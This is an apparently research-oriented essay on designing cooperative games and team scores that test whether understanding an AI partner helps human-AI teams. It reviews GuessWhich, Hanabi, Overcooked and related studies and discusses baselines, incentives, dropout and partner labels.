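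With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth call the gain in accuracy modest, and with about 700 predictions in each phase, it could easily be due to chance. Practice may also have contributed, since the explanations came second. The rise in confidence is much harder to dismiss, so people became surer of their predictions without becoming much better at them.

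The way Hong and Roth altered the questions affected people's accuracy far more than the explanations did. Without explanations, people were right 82% of the time when the change was to a quantifier, such as "all" to "some", but only 36% of the time when the new question reversed an assumption behind the original. Guessing at random would give 50%, so people were systematically wrong on those questions rather than unsure. An experimenter could therefore get a high or low average by changing the mix of questions. For a cooperative game, it makes sense to use the mix that players will meet in the game.

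People who know nothing about an AI may also do well on a quiz by assuming that it is like them, if it mostly acts as a person would. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, paid people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user in problems about risk, delayed rewards, generosity and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals' predictions also followed their own choices, and people with more experience of generative AI were no more accurate. To distinguish this assumption from knowledge of the AI, a quiz needs situations in which the AI and people behave differently. The knowledge prediction test had many of these, because it paired questions with random pictures. A person asked about the colour of an umbrella would object if the picture didn't contain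 one, but Vicki had to name a colour.

Using a second language model in place of human participants would make such tests much cheaper. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes this approach with Normalized Simulatability Gain, which measures how much a model's explanations help another model predict its answers. Such a test can show that an explanation contains useful information, but not that people will find it. When Hong and Roth used language models as predictors, explanations from three models raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one, compared with 2 points for people. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

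### Questions while play is paused

Researchers can find out what players know during a game by stopping it and asking them. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the late 1980s. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a task, what it means and what will happen next. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the screens and asks factual questions, then compares the answers with what was happening in the simulation. The score is usually the share of correct answers.

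The questions cover three levels. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) illustrates them with an air traffic controller. Level 1 is perception, such as knowing where each aircraft is. Level 2 is comprehension, such as knowing where the aircraft are meant to go and what the weather means for them. Level 3 is projection, such as seeing that two aircraft will cross paths.

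Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, adapted SAGAT to an AI teammate that helps a person build a house in Minecraft. Level 1 questions were about what the person and the AI were doing at that moment. Level 2 questions were about what the AI could do and which facts its decisions depended on. Level 3 questions were about what the AI would do next, what it would do if the situation were different, and what would have to change for it to do something useful. Each level had three multiple-choice questions with two to four options each, so a person who guessed would get between a quarter and a half of them right on average.

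Only the second and third levels measure understanding of the AI, since a player can know where a teammate is without knowing how it makes decisions. Experimenters should therefore report each level's score separately. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), participants answered one question per level about each robot vehicle at five pauses, and the researchers combined the scores into a total out of 30. A participant could get ten of those points by perceiving the current situation. A total would also have obscured the result in Minecraft, where explanations improved the higher levels but not the first.

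Pausing can disrupt the game that the experimenter wants to measure. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) lists this disruption among the main drawbacks of freezing a task, along with doubts about the method's validity. Paleja and colleagues worried that interruptions would cause stress and mistakes, so they measured situation awareness in a separate study, in which 48 people watched recorded play that stopped every two minutes. This kept pauses from affecting the team scores, but viewers have more attention to spare than players, and they can learn to expect pauses at regular intervals. The harm from pausing may be small in some settings. Six former fighter pilots did about as well in simulated missions with a pause as without one, although six is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

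Green and colleagues describe an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, which leaves the displays on. Players see that a question is waiting and accept it when they have a quiet moment, and their score is the time they take to answer correctly. In the meta-analyses Green and colleagues cite, this method predicts performance about as well as SAGAT. Asking players to rate their own awareness is easier still, but a common rating scale, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, does not predict scores on factual questions. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the scale's formula as understanding minus the amount by which demand for attention exceeds supply. Two of the three terms are about attention, and critics say the scale mostly measures workload.

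Even good measures of situation awareness predict performance only weakly. *The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) combined 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual effects plausibly ranged from −0.15 to 0.60. Noisy measurement may explain some of this weakness, but the range is wide enough that a high awareness score can't substitute for a high team score.

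### Noise, practice and unstated knowledge

Short quizzes are especially noisy. Bowers and colleagues used only three questions in their reconnaissance study, which allows just four possible scores. If each question had four options, someone guessing at random would get at least two right 16% of the time. Even on a longer test of 50 failure predictions, a person who gets 75% right has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. That is good enough for comparing large groups, but poor for deciding which individual players understand the AI.

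Longer tests also give people more practice. Chandrasekaran and colleagues let each worker take only one test, because what they learned about Vicki would have carried over to the next. A prediction test with feedback before a game teaches players about the AI as well as testing them. Even without feedback, a question about whether the AI can count may make a player suspicious of its counting. To check for this, the experimenter can have some players skip the test and see whether they play differently.

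Good results during practice do not guarantee understanding either. In the 2017 version, some workers trained on sets of 4 to 16 pictures for which Vicki had given the same answer. They guessed that answer 68.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for people training on single pictures. On the final test, which used single pictures for everyone, they scored 41.6%, while the others scored 51.1%. The sets made Vicki's habits easier to spot but harder to apply to a new picture. So the test should use new items in the form players will see.

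All of these tests may miss knowledge that people use but cannot put into words. Researchers can sometimes infer it from choices. Li and Steyvers fitted each person's predictions with the equation

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

where c is the confidence that the AI reports and v is the probability of its being right that the person's predictions imply. The term b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. In one condition, the AI was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident. There, w ended up at about −2.15 for people who learned the pattern and near zero for the 44% who did not. Nobody had to explain the rule to show that they were using it.

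Choices in a game can also show what people understand about the AI. In the guessing game, the experimenter could show players a half-finished round and have them pick the next question from a list. To find out how far each answer would narrow the choice, the experimenter could run the AI on all twenty pictures with every question on the list. A player who regularly picks the most useful questions probably understands something about the AI, even if they can't say what.

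## How to choose a cooperative game and a team score

People can learn a lot about an AI system without improving the team score, if the game gives them no way to use what they know. For understanding to show in the score, a game should meet four conditions:

1. Neither the person nor the AI can do well alone.
2. The person has real choices, and the best choice depends on how the AI behaves.
3. The AI has weaknesses or habits that people can learn in the time they have.
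4. Typical scores are well above what chance would give and well below the best possible.

The second condition is easy to get wrong. In the earlier invented example, there are twenty pictures and the AI answers "2" too often. When it answers "2", a player who trusts its counting is sure that the hidden picture is one of the five that show two people, while a player who knows its habit puts the chance at 36%. But both should try those five pictures first, because each is more likely than any of the others. Both players will need about 9.4 guesses on average, so the better mental model doesn't help.

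Knowing the habit starts to matter when clues conflict. Suppose the player also asks whether it is raining, and the AI, which answers that question correctly 90% of the time, says "yes". Four of the twenty pictures show rain, and none of those four shows two people. A player who expects the AI to count correctly 95% of the time still starts with the two-person pictures and needs 8.3 guesses on average. A player who knows the habit starts with the rainy pictures and needs 5.7.

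An experimenter can do this calculation with the AI's real answers before recruiting participants. If a simulated player with perfect knowledge of the AI barely beats one who accepts every answer, the game is a poor test of understanding, however many people play it.

### Five games compared

In the card game Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. They work together to lay out cards in five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, and a perfect game scores 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives another player a clue about the colour or number of their cards. Clues are limited, discarding earns one back, and the third misplayed card ends the game. A clue is only useful if the partner reads it as intended, so players have good reason to learn how their partner thinks.

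In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models play Hanabi with copies of themselves, and some had habits that a human partner could learn. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two of its three lives and then played cautiously, while Grok-3-mini avoided losing lives throughout. But o4-mini's habits changed with its prompt. It discarded only when the team had run out of clues if the prompt was basic, but more often if the prompt was more detailed. An experimenter who wants to teach people about a language model should therefore choose one prompt first and keep it.

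The scoring rule also affects how noisy the scores are. Ramesh and colleagues let teams that lost all their lives keep their points. If those teams scored 0 instead, one late mistake could lose a team 15 points, and that noise could hide a modest benefit of understanding the model.

The research version of the video game Overcooked takes place in a small grid kitchen. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and deliver the soup, and both receive the same points. Whether they need each other depends on the layout. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) paired people with four trained AI partners in two kitchens. In the divided kitchen, a counter separates the cooks, so neither can make soup alone. In the open kitchen, either cook can do the whole job. The researchers counted useful handovers, in which one player passed on an object that ended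 up in a delivered soup. Teams with more handovers scored higher in the divided kitchen (r = 0.81), but handovers and scores were only weakly related in the open kitchen (r = 0.19).

The first correlation results largely from the layout. Each soup requires three onions and a dish to cross the counter and usually earns 20 points, which works out to one handover for every five points. Teams with each of the four AI partners averaged almost exactly that rate of useful handovers. The correlation still confirms that nobody can score in that layout without their partner. In the open kitchen, the AI partners ignored between 70% and 98% of people's attempts to pass them something. A person who understood this would stop passing and cook alone, so better understanding could raise the score by reducing cooperation.

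A game can require cooperation and still give players few real choices. In a divided kitchen, for example, a cook who has all the onions can do little except pass them. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses a kitchen that gives the person more to decide. Two players each add one ingredient to a salad, and they have to settle on the same one of three possible salads without talking. The person's best choice then depends on which salad the AI is making. In a study with 25 people, teams delivered 79.6% of salads with one trained agent and 52.0% with another, so the score is sensitive to the partner and leaves room for both better and worse results. The better agent also improved over five consecutive attempts. This helps the team but complicates a test of understanding, because the person has less to gain by understanding the AI if it adapts to whatever they do.

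In Paleja and colleagues' Minecraft task, a person and an AI build a four-level house from 89 blocks and other parts as quickly as possible. The AI gathers materials and crafts some items, but only the person can build. They share materials through a chest and cannot talk. The AI infers what the person is doing and uses simple rules to choose its next job, so a person who knows the rules can plan around it. The rules change over five phases, which gives people less time to learn each set. The person can also gather everything alone, though more slowly. The finishing time depends heavily on how well the person plays Minecraft.

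Bowers and colleagues built a reconnaissance game in which a person and an AI each fly an aircraft for four minutes. They identify targets as neutral or hostile, and can risk damage by flying closer to a hostile target to identify its weapons. The AI's aircraft withstands more damage, so it makes sense to let the AI identify weapons. By default the AI flies to the nearest target, but the person can give it an area to search, tell it whether to look for weapons, or steer it directly. Either player can search alone, so this game meets the first condition less well than the others.

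Its score also combines several components. A target earns 10 points, a weapon 5, each remaining health point 70 and each second left over 15, while losing an aircraft subtracts 300 or 400. One health point is worth as much as fourteen weapons. A change in the total could come from better coordination or just from more caution, so experimenters should report the components separately.

| Game | Can one player do well alone? | What the person decides | What there is to learn about the AI | Score |
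|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image guessing | No, only the AI sees the picture | What to ask and which answers to believe | Which questions it gets wrong | Number of guesses |
| Hanabi | No, players cannot see their own cards | Which clues to give and how to read the AI's | How it uses clues and takes risks | 0 to 25 points |
| Overcooked | Depends on the layout | Who does which job and when to hand over | Which jobs it takes and whether it accepts handovers | Deliveries in a fixed time |
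| Minecraft building | The person can, slowly; the AI cannot | What to gather and what to leave to the AI | How it chooses its next job | Time to finish |
| Reconnaissance | Partly | Where to send the AI and how closely to control it | Its search rules and its tougher aircraft | Points for finds, safety and speed |

Image guessing and Hanabi best meet the first two conditions, and both are turn-based, so quick reactions don't matter. Overcooked is a good choice with the right kitchen layout.

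### GuessWhich

The running example comes from GuessWhich, the image-guessing game of Chattopadhyay and colleagues. It goes as follows:

1. The AI, called ALICE, receives a hidden picture. The person sees a pool of similar pictures that includes it. Both get a one-sentence caption, which another program wrote and which is sometimes wrong.
2. The person picks the most likely picture from the caption alone.
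3. The person asks a question, ALICE answers, and the person picks again. They do this nine times.
4. The person clicks on pictures one by one, learning each time whether the guess was right, until they find the hidden picture.

To keep the game from being too easy or too hard, the researchers chose 80 typical pictures and grouped each with others at three levels of similarity, as measured by an image-recognition network. They then selected ten medium-difficulty pools by hand. Players earned $5 for ten games, plus up to $1 for correct picks along the way and up to $2 for finding the hidden picture early in the final guessing.

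The team score is the rank of the hidden picture, meaning the number of the guess that finds it. If r₁ to r_N are the ranks in N games, there are two ways to average them:

Mean rank = (r₁ + … + r_N) / N

Mean reciprocal rank = (1/r₁ + … + 1/r_N) / N

Lower is better for mean rank, and higher is better for mean reciprocal rank. Suppose one player finds the pictures on guesses 1, 1 and 10, and another on guesses 4, 4 and 4. Both have a mean rank of 4, but their mean reciprocal ranks are 0.70 and 0.25. Mean reciprocal rank rewards finding the picture on the first guess and hardly distinguishes a late guess from a very late one. This is a drawback when studying the effect of understanding a model. Somebody who knows that ALICE miscounts might find a picture on guess 5 instead of guess 15, which adds only 0.13 to the reciprocal rank for that game, while going from guess 2 to guess 1 adds 0.5.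 Mean rank is the better main score if the expected benefit is fewer bad mistakes.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared two versions of ALICE. They trained one to imitate people's answers (supervised learning). The other had further training by reinforcement learning, in which it played a guessing game with an AI questioner and both earned rewards for doing well. In earlier tests by Das and colleagues, pairs of AI systems ranked the hidden picture around 1,000th out of about 10,000 before this further training and around 500th after it.

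Twenty-eight people played ten games each with the supervised version, and another 28 played ten each with the reinforcement-trained version, making 560 games in all. The researchers also had two AI questioners play with both versions. The mean ranks were:

| Questioner | Supervised ALICE | Reinforcement-trained ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.86 | 7.19 |
| Supervised AI | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Reinforcement-trained AI | 4.7 | 4.7 |

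People did slightly worse with the reinforcement-trained version than with the supervised one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.44). The mean reciprocal ranks were also close, at 0.25 for the reinforcement-trained version and 0.27 for the supervised one. Players rated the two about equally on accuracy, fluency and four other qualities. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that progress in AI-AI tests does not seem to predict progress with people.

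The table supports a narrower conclusion, because on these pools ALICE's extra training made little difference with AI questioners either. It reduced the mean rank by 0.3 guesses with one questioner and not at all with the other. Extra training for the questioner reduced it by 0.6 to 0.9 guesses. Das and colleagues had trained both members of the pair, so much of their improvement may have come from the questioner, whom a person replaces in GuessWhich. The study also could not rule out a small benefit for people. The difference between the two versions was 0.33 guesses, give or take about 0.76, based on the published margins of error.

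It's also worrying that people did only about 25% better than random guessing. That implies a random guesser would need a little over nine guesses, so the caption and nine answers together saved people just over two. AI questioners did better with the same ALICE, but the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from people misunderstanding ALICE, because the AI questioners also kept track of the answers and compared pictures in a different way.

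Chattopadhyay and colleagues varied the AI but not what people knew about it. They limited everyone to ten games because people who were more familiar with ALICE might do better and bias the comparison. Most of the questions people asked were yes/no questions, followed by questions about colour, and counting questions were also common. The researchers suggest that players may have learned to use ALICE's strengths, but yes/no questions are also an obvious way to narrow down a pool of pictures. A later study varied what players were told by adding explanations to the game.

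### Baselines

Random guessing is a weak baseline for GuessWhich because people also have the caption. A better baseline is a person guessing from the caption alone. If people do as well this way as they do with ALICE's answers, those answers are not helping, and understanding them better can only help if players start asking different questions.

In other games, a person can play alone if the partner stands still. This also helps separate understanding from skill. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a planned study in which 100 people will each play alone and with four types of AI partner. The researchers will compare the partners relative to each person's level, so differences in skill between people will matter much less. The same design would suit Minecraft, where skill varies a lot.

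An experimenter can find out what the AI contributes alone by pairing it with a partner who does nothing. If a team with an active person scores no higher than that pair, the game is not measuring teamwork.

Having two people play together shows how hard the game is without an AI's particular errors. Suppose a human answerer replaced ALICE. If players still needed six guesses, the pictures would be too similar, and teaching people about ALICE could not help them much. If they needed two, a better ALICE would help a lot, and working around its errors might too.

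Pairing the AI with another AI system shows what it can achieve with a very different partner, but the result depends on which partner is chosen. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues found that agents trained together succeeded in every game with their own training partners but in only 18.75% of games with agents from other training runs, which could not follow the private signals they had developed. A fair baseline therefore needs partners that did not train together. With language models, the set-up can matter just as much. DeepSeek R1 averaged 14.2 points in two-player Hanabi in tests by Ramesh and colleagues, but scored 6 in an earlier benchmark.

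The last baseline is a scripted partner that follows a few fixed rules. The experimenter can substitute it for the AI to test whether a trained AI is any better with people. This is worth checking because a scripted partner has beaten trained ones in Overcooked. A script also makes it easy to mark a quiz about the partner, since the experimenter knows exactly what it will do.

A script can also take the person's place. In the open kitchen, Biswas, Palod and colleagues used a script that kept putting onions on the counter for the AI to collect. The most responsive of the four trained agents ignored 76% of these onions. Two agents ignored all of them, and their teams scored nothing. If an AI does not respond even to a perfectly consistent partner, teaching people to cooperate with it is unlikely to help, though teaching them to work around it might.

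### Controlling the AI's speed

In a real-time game, a fast AI can earn most of the score alone. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports that Overcooked runs at ten steps a second and that its trained agents can act at every step, while people take only three or four actions a second.

Suppose a soup takes 60 actions, either player can make one alone, and cooking time doesn't matter. In four minutes, an AI that acts ten times a second makes 40 soups, and a person who acts 3.5 times a second makes 14. If better understanding makes the person 10% more productive, the team score rises from 54 to 55.4 (2.6%). With an AI that acts at the person's speed, it rises from 28 to 29.4 (5%). The gain is 1.4 soups in both cases, but it is about twice as large relative to the score with the slower AI. The slower AI also has less chance to make up for a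 confused partner.

In a study with 119 participants, the researchers who measured these speeds slowed their agents to match people. They warn that this may make the agents worse at planning ahead. Large language models may instead be too slow, taking several seconds to choose an action. *CoWork-X* (2026) notes that real-time Overcooked requires actions in under a second. The person might therefore do most of the work while the model is still choosing an action.

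Turn-by-turn stepping solves both problems. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) ran Overcooked so that the game advanced only when every person and AI had chosen an action. Each game lasted 400 steps, and the team score was the total reward. They also chose layouts where solo routines are not enough for a high score. Thirty people took part, ten of them in teams of one person and one AI. In a kitchen where food has to pass through a chain of steps, these ten averaged 251 points with the best AI partner and 217 and 174 with two others. So differences between partners were still visible with stepping, even in a small study.

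Stepping gives people time to think about what the AI will do next, so understanding it may help more than it would under time pressure. This helps test whether understanding can improve performance at all, but the result may not carry over to driving or flying. The AI can still waste fewer steps than the person, so the baseline with an idle partner is worth keeping.

### How current models do as partners

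Ramesh and colleagues tested models from 2025 in Hanabi. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. Newer models may well do better. None of these games paired a model with a person.

*Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (Virdi and Pu, 2026) tests more recent models in a task much like GuessWhich with the roles reversed. The person sees a simple web page made of boxes and describes it to Claude Opus 4.8, which cannot see it. Claude draws the page, and the person asks for changes until satisfied. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the two pages are, with weights based on the judgements of 19 other people.

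Six people giving the instructions averaged 0.749, while Claude Opus 5 averaged about 0.93 in the same role. As in GuessWhich, the AI pair did better than the human-AI team. The largest difference was in the proportions of the boxes, and people were nearly as good as Claude at conveying their order. Claude scored just as well when the researchers limited it to four boxes per message, so its usual habit of describing the whole page in the first message does not explain its advantage.

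This study is very small, and Virdi and Pu call it exploratory. They based the weights only on pages from human-AI teams, and some of the AI pairs' pages matched the target's proportions more closely than any human-AI team's page did. People may have struggled simply because proportions are hard to judge by eye, but some may not have realised that they could give Claude exact measurements. An experimenter could test this by telling half the participants that they can.

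A press release from Skillprint (2026), a company promoting its own evaluation platform, reports much worse results for AI teams. In its cooperative platform game, a virtual rope connects the players, who have to coordinate their movements. Teams of people won 84% of games, while teams of AI models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, won 14%. There were 800 AI-only games but only 25 human-only games, so the true win rate for people could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 94%, which is still far above 14%.

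The release gives no win rate for the 128 games that mixed people and AI. It reports only that people in these games waited longer, communicated more and fell more often than in all-human teams, and that teams of two people and one AI did better when a person led. The AI win rate dropped as teams grew from two to four agents, so the 14% depends on the mix of team sizes. If the game did not wait for the models to respond, some of the losses may be due to slow responses rather than poor teamwork.

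Independent work on software suggests the same thing. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes an experiment with more than 650 programming tasks, in which the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they had to share the work with another agent. These teams also had no human members.

Current models may be good at exact descriptions and poor at coordinating actions with a partner, but this is only a guess because the tasks differ in so many ways. A model's score with another model may also be a poor predictor of its score with a person. An experimenter should therefore pilot the chosen game with people and the exact model version. In GuessWhich, for example, a current model would probably answer almost every question correctly, so players would have few weaknesses to learn. The experimenter would then need harder pictures or a deliberately weaker model.

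## How to run live games with people fairly

Even a well-chosen game can give a misleading result if the players in one condition know the AI better, try harder or give up sooner than the players in another. All of these problems have remedies, but most of the remedies require more participants, and some introduce a new problem.

### Players who already know the AI

On online labour markets, a small fraction of workers usually does most of the work. Chattopadhyay and colleagues recruited their GuessWhich players on one, so without a limit the same few people might have played many of the games. A player in their fiftieth game knows things about ALICE, the AI that answers questions about the hidden picture, that a newcomer does not. If a few regulars happened to play with one version of ALICE, that version would look better than it was. Such familiarity leakage occurs when what a player learns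 about the AI in one game affects the score in a later game that the experimenter treats as fresh.

This is why Chattopadhyay and colleagues limited each worker to one set of ten games. They had to find 56 people who had never interacted with ALICE, and the supply of new workers limited the study. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had the same trouble with their prediction tests. The tests were also unusually long for the site, at about 10 minutes for failure prediction and 24 for knowledge prediction, which put many workers off. Data collection was so slow that they kept to a small set of questions.

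Even with the one-set rule, people learn within the set. By the end of the tenth game, a player has seen 90 of ALICE's answers. This is fair to both conditions if everyone plays the same number of games, but an average over all ten can hide how the gap between conditions changes. Taught players might score higher at first and untaught players might catch up by the sixth game, so experimenters should also report the scores for each game.

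The rule also doesn't help with knowledge from outside the experiment. Nobody had used ALICE at home, but many participants will have used a commercial language model before they play a game with it. The experimenter can ask about prior use in advance and spread experienced users evenly across the conditions.

### One condition each, or all of them

People also get better at a game as they get used to its controls and rules, even if they learn nothing about their partner. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, gave participants an unpaid practice round in which the program simulated the other two players. This kind of practice lets participants do some of this learning before the real game without revealing anything about their real partners, but it makes the session longer.

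The experimenter then has to decide whether each person plays in one condition or in all of them. If everyone plays in all of them, a skilled player raises the scores in every condition equally, so differences in skill largely cancel out and the study needs fewer people. Experimenters usually randomise the order so that no condition always benefits from coming last.

Random order doesn't work for teaching, because people cannot unlearn what they have been taught. In an invented example, untaught players need 7 guesses and taught players need 6, and practice saves everyone half a guess in the second block of games. Half the players get the lesson before the first block and half before the second:

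| | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson before the second block | 7 (untaught) | 5.5 (taught) |
| Lesson before the first block | 6 (taught) | 5.5 (meant to be untaught, but players remember the lesson) |

The "untaught" blocks average 6.25 guesses and the taught blocks 5.75, so the lesson seems to save half a guess when it really saves a whole one. Comparing only the first blocks gives the right answer, but that is an experiment with one condition per person, and it is simpler to plan it that way from the start. Explanations during play cause a milder version of this problem, since the experimenter can switch them off but players keep whatever they learned.

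Testing each person in several conditions makes more sense when the conditions are different AI partners. Players may still expect the second partner to behave like the first, and playing with many partners is tiring. Mayer, Karny and colleagues (2025) compromised by building five AI partners and having each participant play with only some of them.

### Paying for a score that the AI can spoil

A bonus for a good team score gives players a reason to try, but it also costs them money when the AI makes a mistake. A single wrong answer from ALICE sometimes ruined a game, as did the inaccurate captions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues worried that players would find this unfair, so they put most of the money into the base pay. The $5 base was about $10 an hour, and the two bonuses could add at most $3. They attached the larger bonus to the final guessing because it was closest to the purpose of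 the game. The smaller one paid about a cent for each correct pick along the way.

A small bonus also gives players less reason to think hard, and it can still distort a comparison between two AIs, because people with the better AI earn more for the same effort and may try harder. The experimenter could instead pay players according to how close their score came to that of a simulated player who got the same answers from the AI. This would reward players for playing well rather than for being assigned the better AI, but it is harder to explain and no longer rewards exactly the score the team is supposed to improve.

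Godazgar and colleagues paid players around £6 an hour, plus a bonus of up to £3.06 based on one of the ten rounds, which they picked at random at the end. Players didn't know which round would count, so they had equal reason to try in all of them. This scheme would be harsh with an unreliable AI partner, because one bad answer from the AI in the chosen round could lose a player the whole bonus.

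There is little evidence on how much pay affects results. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, excluding games, in which crowd workers made decisions with an AI. Bonuses appeared in 52 of the papers, but only 12 discussed how pay might have affected the results. The few experiments that deliberately varied pay had mixed results. One found that rewards affected over-reliance on the AI, while another found that the amount at stake made no difference to trust. The review also mentions that the comprehension test can include a question about the pay rule, a simple precaution that few papers report.

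### Players who leave before the end

Chattopadhyay and colleagues discarded the games of workers who left before finishing a set of GuessWhich games. The 56 people who finished were 76.7% of those who started, so about 17 must have left.

Discarding unfinished sets can bias the results if people quit because the AI annoys them, though it is harmless if they leave for reasons unrelated to the game, such as a phone call. Suppose two versions of an AI are equally good, and with either one, half the players need 6 guesses and half need 9, for an average of 7.5. All of version A's players finish, but version B gives more irritating answers, and half of its weaker players quit. The players who stay with B average 7 guesses, so B looks half a guess better because it drove people away. The measured difference between the two versions of ALICE was only a third of a guess. Chattopadhyay and colleagues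 gave one completion rate for both versions together, so readers can't check whether more people quit one than the other.

A lesson before the game can cause the same bias, because people who sit through ten minutes of instruction are probably more patient than those who leave. The control group should therefore do an activity that is just as long and dull.

Dropout is worse when several people have to play together. In the bargaining experiment, 3,249 people joined a group and 2,234 were included in the analysis. Of those lost, 149 had to stop only because someone else in their group had left. A game with one person and one AI avoids losing people this way.

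The best protection against bias from dropout is to reveal the condition as late as possible. Godazgar and colleagues had participants pass a quiz and practise before they saw which players had an AI label, so anyone who left before then cannot have been reacting to the labels. They concede that later dropout may have differed by label. An experimenter should also report how many people left each condition and when, and keep the games those people finished. It is also useful to repeat the analysis with a poor score in place of each missing game, because a result that then disappears depended on the people who left.

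### A human expert posing as an AI

Players' beliefs about their partner could also affect the score, whatever the partner does. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) tested this in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* by having a person pretend to be the AI, which is called a Wizard of Oz design.

Three players steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One controlled left and right, one up and down, and one the speed, and each had a different view. Each trial had 15 rings, which got smaller, and ended early if the team hit or missed one. In the first phase, all three players were participants new to the task. In the second phase, two new participants flew with "Alice", which an introductory video described as a state-of-the-art AI agent. Alice was really an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer. Each team came for three sessions on different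 days.

The 10 all-human teams got through significantly more rings than the 12 teams with Alice (p = 0.0001). Both did about equally well on the easy rings (p = 0.44), but the all-human teams did better on the intermediate rings (p = 0.027) and the hard ones (p = 0.049). Participants who flew with Alice pressed their controls more often and talked less. They rated Alice as less helpful than a human speed pilot after the first session, but not after the third. Their trust in Alice rose from session to session, but their teams did not catch up with the all-human teams.

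Qin and colleagues conclude that the presence of an AI teammate harmed performance. The design does not support that conclusion very well, because much more than the label differed between the two kinds of team:

- They ran the all-human teams first and the Alice teams second, and did not assign people to the two kinds of team at random.
- The third pilot was a novice in one phase and an expert in the other. If the expert flew faster than a novice would, the others had less time to steer, which could explain both the extra button presses and the missed rings. Alice pressed the controls about as often as the human speed pilots did, but a long press counted the same as a short one, so this doesn't show that the speeds were similar.
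- They excluded 13 of the 23 all-human teams, five because somebody could not attend every session and eight because of technical faults. They excluded only one of the 13 Alice teams. If the more committed or capable teams were likelier to get through all three sessions, the surviving all-human teams were an unusually good selection.

The size of the gap is another reason for doubt. The published statistics imply a difference of about two standard deviations, which is very large for a change of label. Qin and colleagues partly attribute the gap to the AI's limited ability to adapt to its teammates. But Alice was a person, so any failure to adapt came from how the experimenter played.

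Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, pooled experiments that matched the performance of the human and AI partners. Across 23 studies, people performed tasks equally well with both (a difference of 0.008 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.12), although they rated the AI partners as less competent. This makes it unlikely that people generally perform much worse when their partner is labelled as an AI. It does not refute Qin and colleagues, because the studies all used pairs and many of the tasks were quite unlike flying a spacecraft.

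### What to tell players about their partner

The effect of a label seems to depend on the game. Godazgar and colleagues assigned "Human" and "AI" labels by a fixed rotation, although people made every decision. In groups with both labels, the players that others saw as AI earned about 18% less per round. But the players were dividing money, so each could gain by offering a supposed machine less, which they couldn't do in a cooperative game. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports no detectable effect of an AI label on cooperation in a group game where players saw only anonymous group results. In *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*, people who thought a teammate was artificial did worse overall but better on the hardest task, the reverse of what Qin and colleagues found.

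An experimenter therefore can't predict how a label will affect play in a new game, and should use the same one in every condition. This takes some care in a study of understanding, because a lesson about the AI's odd habits also reminds people that their partner is a machine. So the control group should also read a text about the AI, but one that doesn't help them play.

Saying nothing about the partner still influences players, because they will decide for themselves whether it is human. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put undisclosed AI agents into text-based teams and then asked 786 people which teammates were human. They did no better than chance, relying on cues such as how fast and how fluently a teammate replied, which had little to do with who was human. Without a label, some players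 will treat the AI as a person and others won't, which adds noise.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) describes a design that uses this uncertainty. Participants learn whether their partner was human or AI only after the task, so researchers can compare what the partner was with what participants thought it was. But participants form these beliefs during the game, which weakens the comparison. Someone may have decided their partner was an AI because it made strange mistakes, and those mistakes would have lowered the score whatever the participant believed.

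To isolate the effect of belief, the experimenter has to assign it at random, which usually means deceiving people. Deception requires ethical approval and a debriefing afterwards, and it does not fool everybody. In the bargaining game, 204 of the 2,227 people who answered (9.2%) said at the end that they had doubted whether the "AI" players were AI. People who learn they were deceived may also be more suspicious in the next study. An experiment on whether understanding an AI helps needs no deception, because the partner is a real AI and the experimenter can say so.

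### Delays and differences in skill

Chattopadhyay and colleagues had to build a system that kept a queue of workers, paired each one with ALICE in real time, and sent each answer to the player's browser when it was ready. Answers can slow down when many people play at once. They may also be slower in one condition than in another, for example if the AI has to generate an explanation as well as an answer. Players in that condition have more time to think, but they may also lose patience. The experimenter can delay the faster answers so that everyone waits equally long, but this slows the whole game and may increase dropout.

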